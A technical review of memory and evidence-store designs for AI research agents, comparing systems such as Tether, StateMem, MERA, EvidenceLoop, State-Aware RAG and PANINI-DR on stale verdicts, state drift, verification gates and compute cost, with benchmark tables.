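In *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) have the model write down the reasons for each memory entry as it stores the entry. They study an agent that publishes software and other files, and remembers which ones passed verification so that it need not check them again. In one of their simulated histories, a library that uses a model signed with a certain key passes verification in session 1. In session 23, the user mentions that someone has revoked the key, and in session 29 the user asks the agent to publish the library. The agent's memory records that the library passed, which was true at the time, and the user did not mention the library when reporting that the key had been revoked.

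The Tether system adds a field to each stored verdict that lists the exact version of everything the verdict depends on. Before the agent reads its memory, a short program follows these links through the whole store. If anything a verdict depends on has failed, or has a newer version on record, the program shows the verdict as "not established" instead of "passed". The agent then runs the check again. Following the links takes no model calls and less than a millisecond.

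In the main test, 60 simulated worlds produced 720 requests covering 2,903 objects, with OpenAI's gpt-6-luna as the model. Mem0, Graphiti and A-Mem are existing memory systems:

| Memory | Published despite a failure in something they rest on | Checks per request |
|---|---|---|
| None (check everything) | 0% | 4.05 |
| Separate facts, no links | 61.9% | 1.08 |
| Mem0 | 42.2% | 2.01 |
| A-Mem | 8.9% | 3.45 |
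| Graphiti | 8.7% | 3.35 |
| Tether | 0.3% | 2.54 |

Tether was nearly as safe as checking everything and needed 37% fewer checks. Withdrawing every earlier verdict after any failure was just as safe, but it took 32% more checks than Tether.

Better retrieval would not solve the problem for a memory without links. When the agent's view of its memory did not include the failure, it published 645 of the 657 affected objects it judged from an outdated "passed" verdict. When the failure was in view, it still published 199 of 318. Even when the model could see the whole store while both writing and reading, it published 25% of the objects with a failure further up the chain of dependence. Working out that chain afterwards is much harder for the model than recording each link while it is in view.

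Two details of Tether's design are worth copying. Tether itself decides which verdicts to withdraw, and it does so each time the agent reads its memory, without changing the stored verdicts. When Wang and colleagues had it save the withdrawals instead, the share of unsafe publications rose from 0.3% to 2.0%, because the model later treated the saved values as things someone had told it. Showing the agent the records behind each verdict and letting it judge for itself required fewer checks, but the share rose to 2.6%.

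Tether withdraws some passing verdicts unnecessarily because it treats a newer version of a component as a reason to check again, even though the new version doesn't make the old one faulty. It withdrew 9.6% of the passing verdicts on objects that were still sound, all for this reason. A fresh check doesn't clear the warning.

### When nobody recorded the reasons

In the main test, the user stated what an object was built from in the same message that asked for its verification, so the model could hardly miss the link. Wang and colleagues ran a smaller test in which this information sometimes came in a separate session:

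| When the user stated the relation | Links recorded | Published despite a failure in something they rest on |
|---|---|---|
| With the request to verify | 100% | 0.6% |
| One session earlier | 84.0% | 9.4% |
| Two sessions later | 65.8% | 22.1% |

Missing links account for nearly all of the failures. The agent published 1 of 370 affected objects when the chain of links was complete, and 40 of 81 when a link was missing. The risk of a gap, like the risk of an error, grows with the length of the chain. If 10% of links are missing, a chain of three has a 27% chance of a gap (1 − 0.9³). When the researchers deleted links at random, Tether's failure rate was close to the chance of a gap multiplied by the failure rate of a memory with no links. A memory with no links failed on 71% of objects three or more links away, so the estimated failure rate in this example is about 19%.

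A weaker model also misses the failures themselves. With Qwen3.5-35B-A3B in place of gpt-6-luna, the agent published 30.1% of the objects with a failure further up. In about half of these cases a link was missing, and in the rest the model had never recorded the failure. With this model, Tether did worse than a memory without links on objects that had themselves failed (24.4% against 8.8%). Wang and colleagues conclude that an agent with incomplete links should check everything if even one mistake is unacceptable.

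A verdict may have no recorded links because it depends on nothing else, or because the model missed what it depends on. Tether treats the two cases alike. A safer store would mark the second case as "reasons unknown" and have the planner recheck such entries before relying on them.

The simulated agent in this test had a verification tool that was always right, and the user stated every dependency. The planner in a multi-hop chain has no such tool, and there may be no document stating that a birthplace depends on a name. But the system around the planner can log which entries were in the planner's context when it wrote a query, without relying on the model to remember them. Such a log would list too many dependencies rather than too few, which is less harmful. When Wang and colleagues added false links equal to 20% of the real ones, the agent ran twice as many checks on sound objects but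 published almost no additional faulty ones.

### Outdated values in plain view

Correcting the store does not help if the planner reads the new value but acts on the old one. In *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) call this state drift, a failure in which a fact, constraint or dependency is in the agent's context, but the agent acts on a stale or incomplete version of it. State drift differs from factual drift because the agent already has the evidence it needs.

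They sorted the failures on several existing benchmarks by cause:

| Benchmark | Failures examined | Share that were state drift |
|---|---|---|
| LongMemEval, with all the evidence supplied | 36 | 44.4% |
| MemoryArena, shopping | 200 | 63.5% |
| MemoryArena, search | 200 | 38.5% |
| MemoryArena, travel | 200 | 19.0% |

These are shares of failures, not of all answers. On LongMemEval, DeepSeek-V4-Flash got 270 of 306 questions right, so the 16 cases of state drift were about 5% of all answers.

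The definition also covers overlooked facts that never changed. In one case, a user mentions a small fish tank that she set up for a friend's child, and later talks at length about two tanks of her own. Asked how many tanks she has, counting the child's, the model answers two. Only 2 of the 16 cases came from questions about updated information, while 10 came from questions that combined facts from several sessions. On this evidence, models overlook minor facts more often than they use outdated ones.

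Judges often disagreed about what counts as state drift. On LongMemEval, two passes by the same model had a kappa of 0.67, but DeepSeek and GPT-4o had a kappa of only 0.37. The 44.4% counts only the failures that both models labelled state drift, while DeepSeek alone labelled 63.9% that way and GPT-4o 55.6%. The MemoryArena rates have no confirmation from a second model family. Two people also labelled 12 cases, half of them chosen because the judges had disagreed. One person found state drift in 8% of the cases and the other in 25%, while the judge had found it in 50%. Fan and colleagues therefore treat all their rates as upper limits.

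Letting DeepSeek-V4-Flash think longer doesn't seem to help. On 50 questions, it got 84% right without its reasoning mode and 76% with it, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Dated records of superseded facts

One way to keep an outdated value from the planner is to mark it as superseded. The store keeps the old entry, with its dates, and adds the new one beside it. Suppose the question is about the mayor of the town where the architect was born:

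| Claim | Valid from | Valid until | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| X is mayor of the town | May 2019 | May 2025 | Superseded |
| Y is mayor of the town | May 2025 | – | Current |

The planner normally receives only the second row, but the system can fetch the first if the question is who was mayor when building B reopened in 2023. The store would have lost this answer if it had overwritten X.

The dates also help distinguish a fact that changed from one that was never true. X was mayor until 2025, so conclusions about earlier years still stand, and the system needs to recheck only those about the present. The engineer never designed building B, so any conclusion that rests on that claim is unsupported, whatever its date. The system should mark an entry that was never true as withdrawn, because "superseded" would suggest that the engineer had once been the designer.

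Fan and colleagues built a memory of this kind, called StateMem. It records when each fact was stated if the conversation has dates, marks superseded facts and hides them from the model that answers. It also records which facts depend on which. When a fact changes, StateMem leaves those that directly depend on it in view but flags them for rechecking. They tested it on 322 questions about long conversations in which facts and decisions change, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the model:

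| What the model had | Right answers |
|---|---|
| The whole conversation | 14.9% |
| Extracted facts | 17.4% |
| Extracted facts, with superseded ones marked | 29.8% |
| Full StateMem | 36.3% |
| Full StateMem without the dependency flags | 37.3% |

Marking superseded facts brought the largest gain with this model, 12.4 points, but only 1.6 points with the smaller Qwen-3.5-9B. The full system also includes an instruction to recalculate values that may have changed, and accuracy was about 6 points lower without it. Fan and colleagues regard these margins as an upper limit, because the questions were designed to trigger the errors that StateMem was built to avoid.

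StateMem's dependency flags did not help overall, which seems to contradict the results for Tether. On the long conversations, the flags lowered accuracy by 12.5 points on questions about decisions that should stand despite changes around them. StateMem's model has to interpret a flag without new evidence, whereas Tether's agent can run a check. This suggests that a system should flag dependent entries only if the planner can then look for evidence.

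A persistent record may not be necessary while the conversation still fits in the model's context. Fan and colleagues also had the model write out the history of each relevant value just before answering, with the most recent value taking precedence. Qwen-3.5-9B answered about 57% of a 60-question sample correctly this way, compared with 28% using StateMem on the same scenarios. Once the chain is too long for the context, the system has to rely on its store for the early parts.

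Some memory systems set the end date automatically. Zep stores facts as links between entities in a knowledge graph and records the period for which each fact holds. When a newer fact contradicts an old one, Zep ends the old fact's period. But many failures contradict nothing in the store. "Someone revoked the key" concerns only one entity, so it may not become a link. When Wang and colleagues tested Graphiti, the software behind Zep, 56 of 240 such failures left no fact about the failed object. Graphiti set an end date for only 90 of 184 earlier facts recording that a failed object had passed.

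All of these methods also correct the store only when new evidence arrives. If the town elects another mayor and the planner never searches again, the store still lists Y as the current mayor. Ding and colleagues found no memory store for research agents that rechecks its entries when conditions change. A developer could give each entry a date for its next check, soon for officeholders and prices, and much later, if at all, for the architect of a finished building.

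## Running planner, feedback and evidence store together

Most of the studies so far test one part at a time, such as a trained planner with no store or a checker with all its evidence supplied. Parts that work well alone may not work well together. A planner may ignore what is in the store, for example, and a strict gate may leave it with too little to build on. The developers of four systems combined several parts and then tested what happens when some are missing:

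| System | What its developers trained | What enters the store | What the checker judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| MERA | The planner | Retrieved facts that pass a gate | Whether a fact helps to answer the question |
| EvidenceLoop | Nothing | Everything the agents retrieve | Whether stored sources support a proposed answer |
| State-Aware RAG | The model that maintains the store | Whatever that model keeps | The quality of each step, during training |
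| PANINI-DR | Nothing | Answers to sub-questions | Whether the cited passages support each answer |

Only MERA joins a trained planner to a gate and a store.

### How MERA searches

Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Retrieve Missing Evidence for Long-Term Memory QA*, built MERA to answer questions about long conversations. Before any question arrives, a model splits each turn of the conversation into short facts that make sense alone, and labels them with the speaker, date and turn. This searchable memory stays fixed. For each question, MERA also builds a temporary evidence store in the form of a graph:

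1. A model picks out the main people, events or ideas in the question as starting points for the graph.
2. The planner reads the question, the graph and its own earlier queries, and writes a few queries for what is still missing.
3. The system searches the whole memory, leaving out anything it has already retrieved. For each match, it fetches all the facts from the same turn.
4. A larger model acts as the gate. It admits facts that help to answer the question, adds them to the graph with links to their turns, and judges whether the evidence is now sufficient.
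5. The loop repeats until the planner or the gate judges the evidence sufficient, several rounds bring nothing new, or the system reaches its limit on rounds.

For the river question, the system would first add the architect's name to the graph, and the planner could then query his birthplace. Because each search covers the whole memory, the system can also find facts about people who are not yet in the graph.

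MERA's gate reads the extracted facts but never the original turns, so it cannot detect a memory that the conversation doesn't support. In Liu and Zhao's audit, about a fifth of the memories that models wrote from conversations had no support in those conversations. The graph also never removes evidence once it is admitted. When two values conflict, it keeps both, whereas ReTree would withdraw the refuted one.

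### A logged run

In one run, a user asks which social media platform they gained the most followers on over the past month. The first search finds that the user's Twitter following grew from 420 to 540 and their Facebook following stayed at about 800. Both facts pass the gate.

In round 2, the planner searches for Twitter and Facebook by name and repeats a general query about which platform grew most, but these queries add no new platform. Similar queries in round 3 retrieve evidence that the user gained about 200 followers on TikTok in three weeks. The gate admits this evidence. In round 4, the planner searches for TikTok by name, which adds nothing. The run stops after six rounds because the search is exhausted, and MERA correctly answers TikTok.

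Deng and colleagues present this as an example of evidence guiding the search, and the queries do include each platform's name once it is in the graph. But the log doesn't record which query found the TikTok fact. The general query was identical in rounds 2 and 3, and repeating a query returns the next-best matches because the system excludes what it has already retrieved. The system may therefore have found the decisive fact by working further down one list of results, which it could have done without the graph.

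### A reward for missing evidence

The planner has only 0.6 billion parameters. It learns through GRPO, in which several outputs for the same situation compete. Each training question comes with a list of the turns that contain its evidence, known as gold evidence. If x is the share of the missing gold evidence that a set of queries recovers, and p is the share that earlier rounds had already found, then

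reward = x[1 + p(1 − x)]

With six gold items, this gives:

| Already found | Newly found | x | p | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 6 | 2 of the 4 missing | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| 4 of 6 | 1 of the 2 missing | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 4 of 6 | Both missing items | 1 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Any number | Only items found before | 0 | Any | 0 |

The planner gets no reward for finding evidence it has already found, and rewording a query makes no difference if it retrieves the same evidence. The reward also doesn't depend on a judge that the planner could exploit, though it includes small penalties for too many keywords and for outputs of unsuitable length.

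Deng and colleagues intend the term with p to encourage the planner to keep searching once it has found part of the evidence. But GRPO compares outputs that start from the same state and share the same p, so the term can't make late searches count for more than early ones overall. It mainly brings the advantage for partial recovery closer to that for full recovery. If three outputs recover none, half and all of the missing evidence, the one that recovers half has an advantage of 0 when p is 0 and about +0.22 when p is 0.67.

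A query is rewarded for retrieving a gold turn even if the gate then rejects that turn. The reward also requires gold evidence for every question. This is feasible for generated conversations but much harder on the open web, where many pages may contain the same fact and retrieving one that isn't labeled as gold would go unrewarded.

### Does the planner's gain depend on the store?

Deng and colleagues tested MERA on LoCoMo, which has 1,986 questions about ten long conversations, and on 101 questions from LongMemEval-S. Qwen3-30B served as the gate and wrote the answers. They also replaced the graph with a flat list of admitted evidence. The scores for the flat list below come from subtracting the gaps they report:

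| Planner | LoCoMo, graph | LoCoMo, flat list | LongMemEval-S, graph | LongMemEval-S, flat list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, untrained | 68.4% | 54.4% | 59.8% | 54.5% |
| 0.6B, trained | 77.4% | 63.0% | 71.3% | 55.1% |
| 30B, untrained | 73.3% | 63.7% | 67.3% | 60.1% |

The trained small planner beats one about fifty times its size when the evidence store is a graph, but the large planner leads on both sets when the store is a flat list.

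Training the planner adds 9.0 points on LoCoMo with the graph and 8.6 without it, so its benefit there barely depends on the graph. On LongMemEval-S, training adds 11.5 points with the graph and less than one without it, which suggests that training and the graph depend on each other. But that set is small, and the trained planner beats the large one there by only four questions.

The flat version also lacks the mechanisms that track the state of the search, so the two versions differ in more than the shape of the list. The search settings may also differ. In a separate test with the number of results and rounds used for the flat list, MERA scored 75.7% on LoCoMo, slightly below the 77.4% in the table. Both versions keep the gate, and no test removes it alone, so its contribution to these scores is unknown.

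On LoCoMo, the trained planner ended with 80.5% of the gold evidence and the untrained one with 51.4%, a gap of 29.1 points. The gap was already 18.2 points after the first round, when the graph contained only starting points from the question. About 63% of the improvement in recall therefore came from better opening queries, and at most 37% from better use of stored evidence.

The choice of search engine also matters. The figures above come from a search by meaning, but in an earlier test with keyword search, the untrained planner ended with 76.1% of the evidence and the trained one with 77.6%. Other settings may have differed between the tests, but training seems to have mostly taught the planner to write queries that suit one kind of search. A developer should try another search engine before paying for training.

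The system sometimes answered wrongly even when it had found all the evidence. On LongMemEval-S, the trained planner's final recall was 98.9%, yet more than a quarter of the answers were wrong. In one run that Deng and colleagues analysed, a model classified 27 of the 31 wrong answers as coming after the system had found the evidence. Of these 27, 14 were on questions about time, where the answering model often made errors in calculating dates that better planning or storage won't correct.

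### EvidenceLoop and questions without hints

The river question is easier to plan for because its wording gives the steps in order: architect, birthplace, river. *Demystifying Deep Search* (2025) introduces WebDetective, a set of 200 questions that give no such hints. One asks who Kane Cornes's father is. The researchers removed the direct link from a copy of Wikipedia and masked the names along one route, so each person is visible only from the previous page. On this route, the agent has to find Kane's brother, then the brother's stepmother, then her husband.

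The benchmark also measures whether an agent had enough information to answer, counting the pages it visited and what it could recall when asked directly. GPT-5 had enough for 79.0% of the questions but answered only 50.5% correctly. For DeepSeek-R1, the figures were 61.5% and 20.0%.

The researchers built EvidenceLoop to close this gap. Three agents search in parallel for up to three rounds. Every result goes into a shared memory with an ID number, and a summary of the useful findings, with their ID numbers, goes to the next round. An agent that proposes an answer must split it into claims and cite the ID number of a source for each. A verifier then opens the full sources and checks whether they support the claims, whether the claims lead to the answer, and whether the answer fits the question. If any check fails, the verifier sends back the reason.

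EvidenceLoop raised accuracy from 20.5% to 28.5% with a later version of DeepSeek-R1, and from 19.0% to 23.5% with GLM-4.5-Air. The ablation, done with DeepSeek-R1, doesn't report accuracy. It gives a score for how well the system turns sufficient evidence into right answers:

| Version | Use of evidence (F1) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary search agent | 16.4 |
| EvidenceLoop | 25.0 |
| EvidenceLoop without its memory | 24.4 |
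| EvidenceLoop without verification | 23.5 |

Removing either the memory or the verifier leaves most of the gain intact. Each may compensate for the loss of the other, but a simpler explanation is that up to nine search attempts work better than one. The test did not include a version with nine attempts but no memory or verifier. The memory seems to help more with finding evidence, since removing it lowered the search score from 71.5% to 63.0%.

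### State-Aware RAG: training the part that keeps the store

*Reasoning with Memory* (Man, Tal and colleagues, 2026) describes State-Aware RAG, a system in which a fixed planner model asks sub-questions and answers them. A second model with 4 billion parameters, the extractor, picks out what matters from each set of search results, reconciles it with the memory, and updates the memory after each answer. The extractor is trained, but the planner and search engine are not. During training, a judge scores every intermediate answer and the final one, and the extractor learns from a weighted sum of the intermediate and final scores.

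The system can follow a single chain or search a tree of chains that share one memory. Man and colleagues ran their ablations on the 125 questions of Bamboogle:

| Version | Single chain | Tree search |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 62.8% | 65.7% |
| Trained with the final-answer reward only | 61.7% | 63.2% |
| Trained with the step reward only | 61.3% | 64.0% |
| Extractor prompted but not trained | 57.4% | 59.2% |
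| No memory update after each answer | 58.9% | 59.5% |
| No filtering of search results | 55.2% | 56.3% |
| No extractor | 34.7% | 39.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet as extractor | 69.7% | 74.5% |

Having a component that filters and stores results matters much more here than how it was trained. Adding the step reward to the final-answer reward gained 1.1 points on single chains, or about one question, and 2.5 points with tree search, or about three questions. Replacing the trained extractor with Claude gained 7 to 9 points and needed no training, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet also judged the answers.

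The extractor can also let errors into the store. The judge compares each answer with the information the extractor selected, so an answer that follows from a misread page could score well. This store, too, lacks an independent check against sources.

### PANINI-DR: structured state against prose notes

PANINI-DR (Turali, Rajesh and colleagues, 2026) is the system closest to the loop in the opening section, and it required no model training. A planner turns the question into a graph of sub-questions, each with a blank for the answer and the conditions the answer must satisfy. Researcher agents fill the blanks. For each proposed answer, a verifier checks whether the cited passages support it and whether they rule out plausible alternatives. If they do both, the answer enters the shared workspace, where other agents can use it.

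To answer one logged question, a researcher agent had to find a short film whose editor had also worked on a second film. The agent proposed the surname Georgopoulos. The verifier rejected it because the surname alone did not distinguish the editor from another listed editor. The agent then found credits with the full name, Giorgos Georgopoulos, for both films, and this answer passed. Of 101 proposals that passed after an earlier rejection, 77 had a different answer or different sources.

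All the tests used gpt-oss-120b as the research model. To find out whether structure helps, Turali and colleagues compared two reduced versions on 150 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, which describe their answers through detailed clues. One kept its progress as prose notes and reports. The other had a plan that it could revise, with each finding attached to its sub-question. Both kept the researchers and the verifier. The fallback in the table is a final model call that answers when the search has ended without an answer:

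| Version | Accuracy without fallback | Accuracy with fallback | Prompt tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prose notes | 41.3% | 56.7% | 1.38 million |
| Plan and linked findings | 58.0% | 73.3% | 1.78 million |
| Full system | 46.7% | 73.3% | 1.43 million |

The structured version was 16.7 points better than prose notes without the fallback (95% interval 8.0 to 25.3), and its lead was about the same with the fallback. When its findings introduced names that were not in the question, 77.4% of those names appeared in a later search, compared with 32.1% for prose notes. This is good evidence that a planner uses a store better when each entry is linked to the sub-question it answers, although the structured version also used 29% more prompt tokens.

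The full system, in the bottom row, adds a quick first lookup, a dedicated reading tool, calculations in code and stricter evidence checks. With the fallback, it is exactly as accurate as the reduced version, but without the fallback it is 11 points less accurate. It uses fewer tokens, and slightly more of its right answers can be recovered from the saved evidence (70.7% of all questions, compared with 68.7%).

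Turali and colleagues also come closest to testing a gate alone. They removed the verifier and citation checks but kept the workspace and research tools. The full checking policy scored 16.0 points higher than this reduced version on BrowseComp-Plus. The full policy also allowed up to five further attempts after a rejection, so some of the gain may come from extra research rather than from keeping false claims out.

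### Answers the gate never approved

Much of PANINI-DR's accuracy comes from a fallback that bypasses the gate. When the search ends without an approved answer, the fallback answers from the stored findings and up to four recent articles, with no further search. On BrowseComp-Plus, the fallback got 40 of 60 questions right (67%), and the normal route got 70 of the other 90 right (78%). This difference is smaller than one would hope for from a strict gate.

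A gate can reject a correct answer, as happened in the Fort Santiago case. The task was to find the English name of a sixteenth-century structure. An agent proposed the correct name several times, but the system rejected it because passages about the fort's location, construction and destruction were not attached. The fallback then gave the name from the saved articles.

EvidenceLoop has a similar last resort, in which a model tries to answer from the accumulated evidence after the final round. This may be why it was no better than plain DeepSeek-R1 at declining to answer when evidence was missing. Its F1 for appropriate refusals was 18.0, compared with 18.8 for DeepSeek-R1.

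A fallback makes sense if the aim is to get as many right answers as possible. In a system meant to prevent drift, a fallback answer should be labelled as never approved. PANINI-DR uses such a label inside its workspace. When its retries run out, it can admit a finding with a warning, which happened for 0.3% of findings on BrowseComp-Plus and 6.5% on MoNaCo, a set with many list questions. But later steps can still use these findings, and results calculated from them don't inherit the warning, so a false claim could carry over into later results without a label.

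Changing the plan can also leave errors in place. PANINI-DR reopens many of the findings that depend on a changed sub-question, but its rules miss some, and replacing a value reopens none of the findings that depend on it. In one logged run, a wrong final answer therefore remained after later edits to the plan. ReTree uses a cruder rule, deleting everything below a corrected fact, which would probably have removed that answer.

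### What the parts cost

The studies count different things, so the table doesn't give one total. It shows where each system spends its effort:

| Part | Per question | In advance |
|---|---|---|
| MERA: trained 0.6B planner | 6.6 model calls, 48 seconds | About 35,800 generated questions with gold evidence |
| MERA: untrained 30B planner | 10.9 model calls, 156 seconds | No labels |
| MERA: searchable memory | – | 168,000 tokens per LoCoMo conversation, 421,000 per LongMemEval-S history |
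| MERA: planning, gate and answer | 15,300 tokens on LoCoMo, 17,400 on LongMemEval-S | – |
| EvidenceLoop: parallel search | Up to 9 search attempts, plus summaries and checks | No labels |
| State-Aware RAG: single chain | 12.7 calls to the answering model | 871 questions with answers, about 10,000 reasoning paths, and judge calls for every step |
| State-Aware RAG: tree search | 85.9 calls to the answering model | The same |
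| PANINI-DR: plan and linked findings | 400,000 more prompt tokens than prose notes | No labels |

Training makes MERA faster to run because a small planner replaces a large one. MERA uses most of its tokens to build the memory, so it saves tokens only if people ask several questions about the same history. On LongMemEval-S, putting the whole history in the model's context takes about 105,000 tokens per question, so MERA uses fewer tokens in total from the fifth question onward.

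Tree search is hard to justify on these figures. It needs nearly seven times as many calls as a single chain, and it raised accuracy on 2WikiMultihopQA from 62.6% to 63.5% as scored by the judge. Man and colleagues report a gain of 2.6 points, but they count an answer as correct if it contains the reference text.

Systems that skip training use more computation on each question. PANINI-DR needs no labels, whereas ProRAG needed 8,255 judged pairs for its step grader alone. But PANINI-DR sends 19 times as many prompt tokens as SLEUTH, the strongest competing system in its tests. Much of this is repeated text that the server doesn't have to process again, so Turali and colleagues estimate the actual computation at 7.3 times SLEUTH's.

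### Simpler ways to spend the same compute

PANINI-DR uses about seven times as much computation as one run of SLEUTH, a simpler system that keeps a running record of facts, hypotheses and open questions. A fair comparison should give the simpler system similar resources, and the PANINI-DR paper has the most direct test of this kind. One SLEUTH run answered 57.3% of the BrowseComp-Plus questions correctly. Turali and colleagues also ran SLEUTH eight times per question and took the most common answer, which used 12% more computation than PANINI-DR. Accuracy rose to 64.7%, still below PANINI-DR's 73.3%.

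Repeated runs therefore closed almost half of the 16-point gap. The remaining gap of 8.6 points, or 13 questions, is suggestive but not conclusive if the margin of error is similar to the one in the test of prose notes, about 9 points either way. Giving SLEUTH more turns within a single run did not steadily improve its score, while PANINI-DR rose to 76.0% when its researchers had 80 turns instead of 20.

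When the material fits in the context window, including all of it can work about as well as MERA, or better. On LoCoMo, Qwen3-30B got 74.9% right with the whole conversation in its context and 77.4% with MERA. With GPT-4o-mini, the whole conversation gave 71.8% and MERA 67.0%. On LongMemEval-S, where histories are longer, Qwen3-30B scored 71.3% with MERA and 54.8% with the full history, but the 54.8% did not come from Deng and colleagues' own runs. It equals exactly 274 of the benchmark's 500 questions and no whole number of the 101 test questions, so the two scores probably cover different sets of questions.

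Neither of the other two systems has a comparison at equal compute. EvidenceLoop is compared with a single run of the same model, and State-Aware RAG is compared with systems that use answering models of similar size but not necessarily similar amounts of compute.

Using a stronger model may be the simplest option. On WebDetective, OpenAI's o3-Pro with an ordinary search loop answered 56.0% of the questions, about twice EvidenceLoop's 28.5% with the later version of DeepSeek-R1. The comparison is rough, because o3-Pro probably costs far more to run. EvidenceLoop also scored 49% to 56% in a separate test of its settings, and *Demystifying Deep Search* doesn't explain why those scores are so much higher than its main results.

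### Stronger models

State-Aware RAG also improved with better components, without retraining. On Bamboogle, replacing the 8-billion-parameter answering model with Claude 3.7 Sonnet raised accuracy by 16.5 points, and replacing the fixed copy of Wikipedia with Google Search raised it by 22.2 points. These results show that the memory still works with a stronger model, but not whether a stronger model needs it, because there is no matching run of Claude without the memory.

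The benefit could shrink as models improve. These systems work partly by compensating for models that lose track of their evidence, a problem that varies widely between models. All of PANINI-DR's results use gpt-oss-120b. In the WebDetective tests, that model had enough information to answer only 16% of the questions with an ordinary search loop, the lowest share of any model tested. A plan that records what is still missing may help such a model more than it would help GPT-5, which had enough for 79%.

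The benefit could also grow, because a better verifier makes fewer false refusals and a better planner uses the evidence store more fully. The result of replacing State-Aware RAG's extractor with Claude suggests this.

None of the four papers reports a test in which a leading 2026 model did the research. Turali and colleagues used GPT-5.6 models, but only to grade and audit answers. Some individual parts have been tested with newer models, such as Tether's memory with gpt-6-luna and feedback on whole reports with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. For a developer who already uses a frontier model, the most useful experiment would be to run it with and without a gated store at the same total cost, counting unsupported steps as well as right answers.
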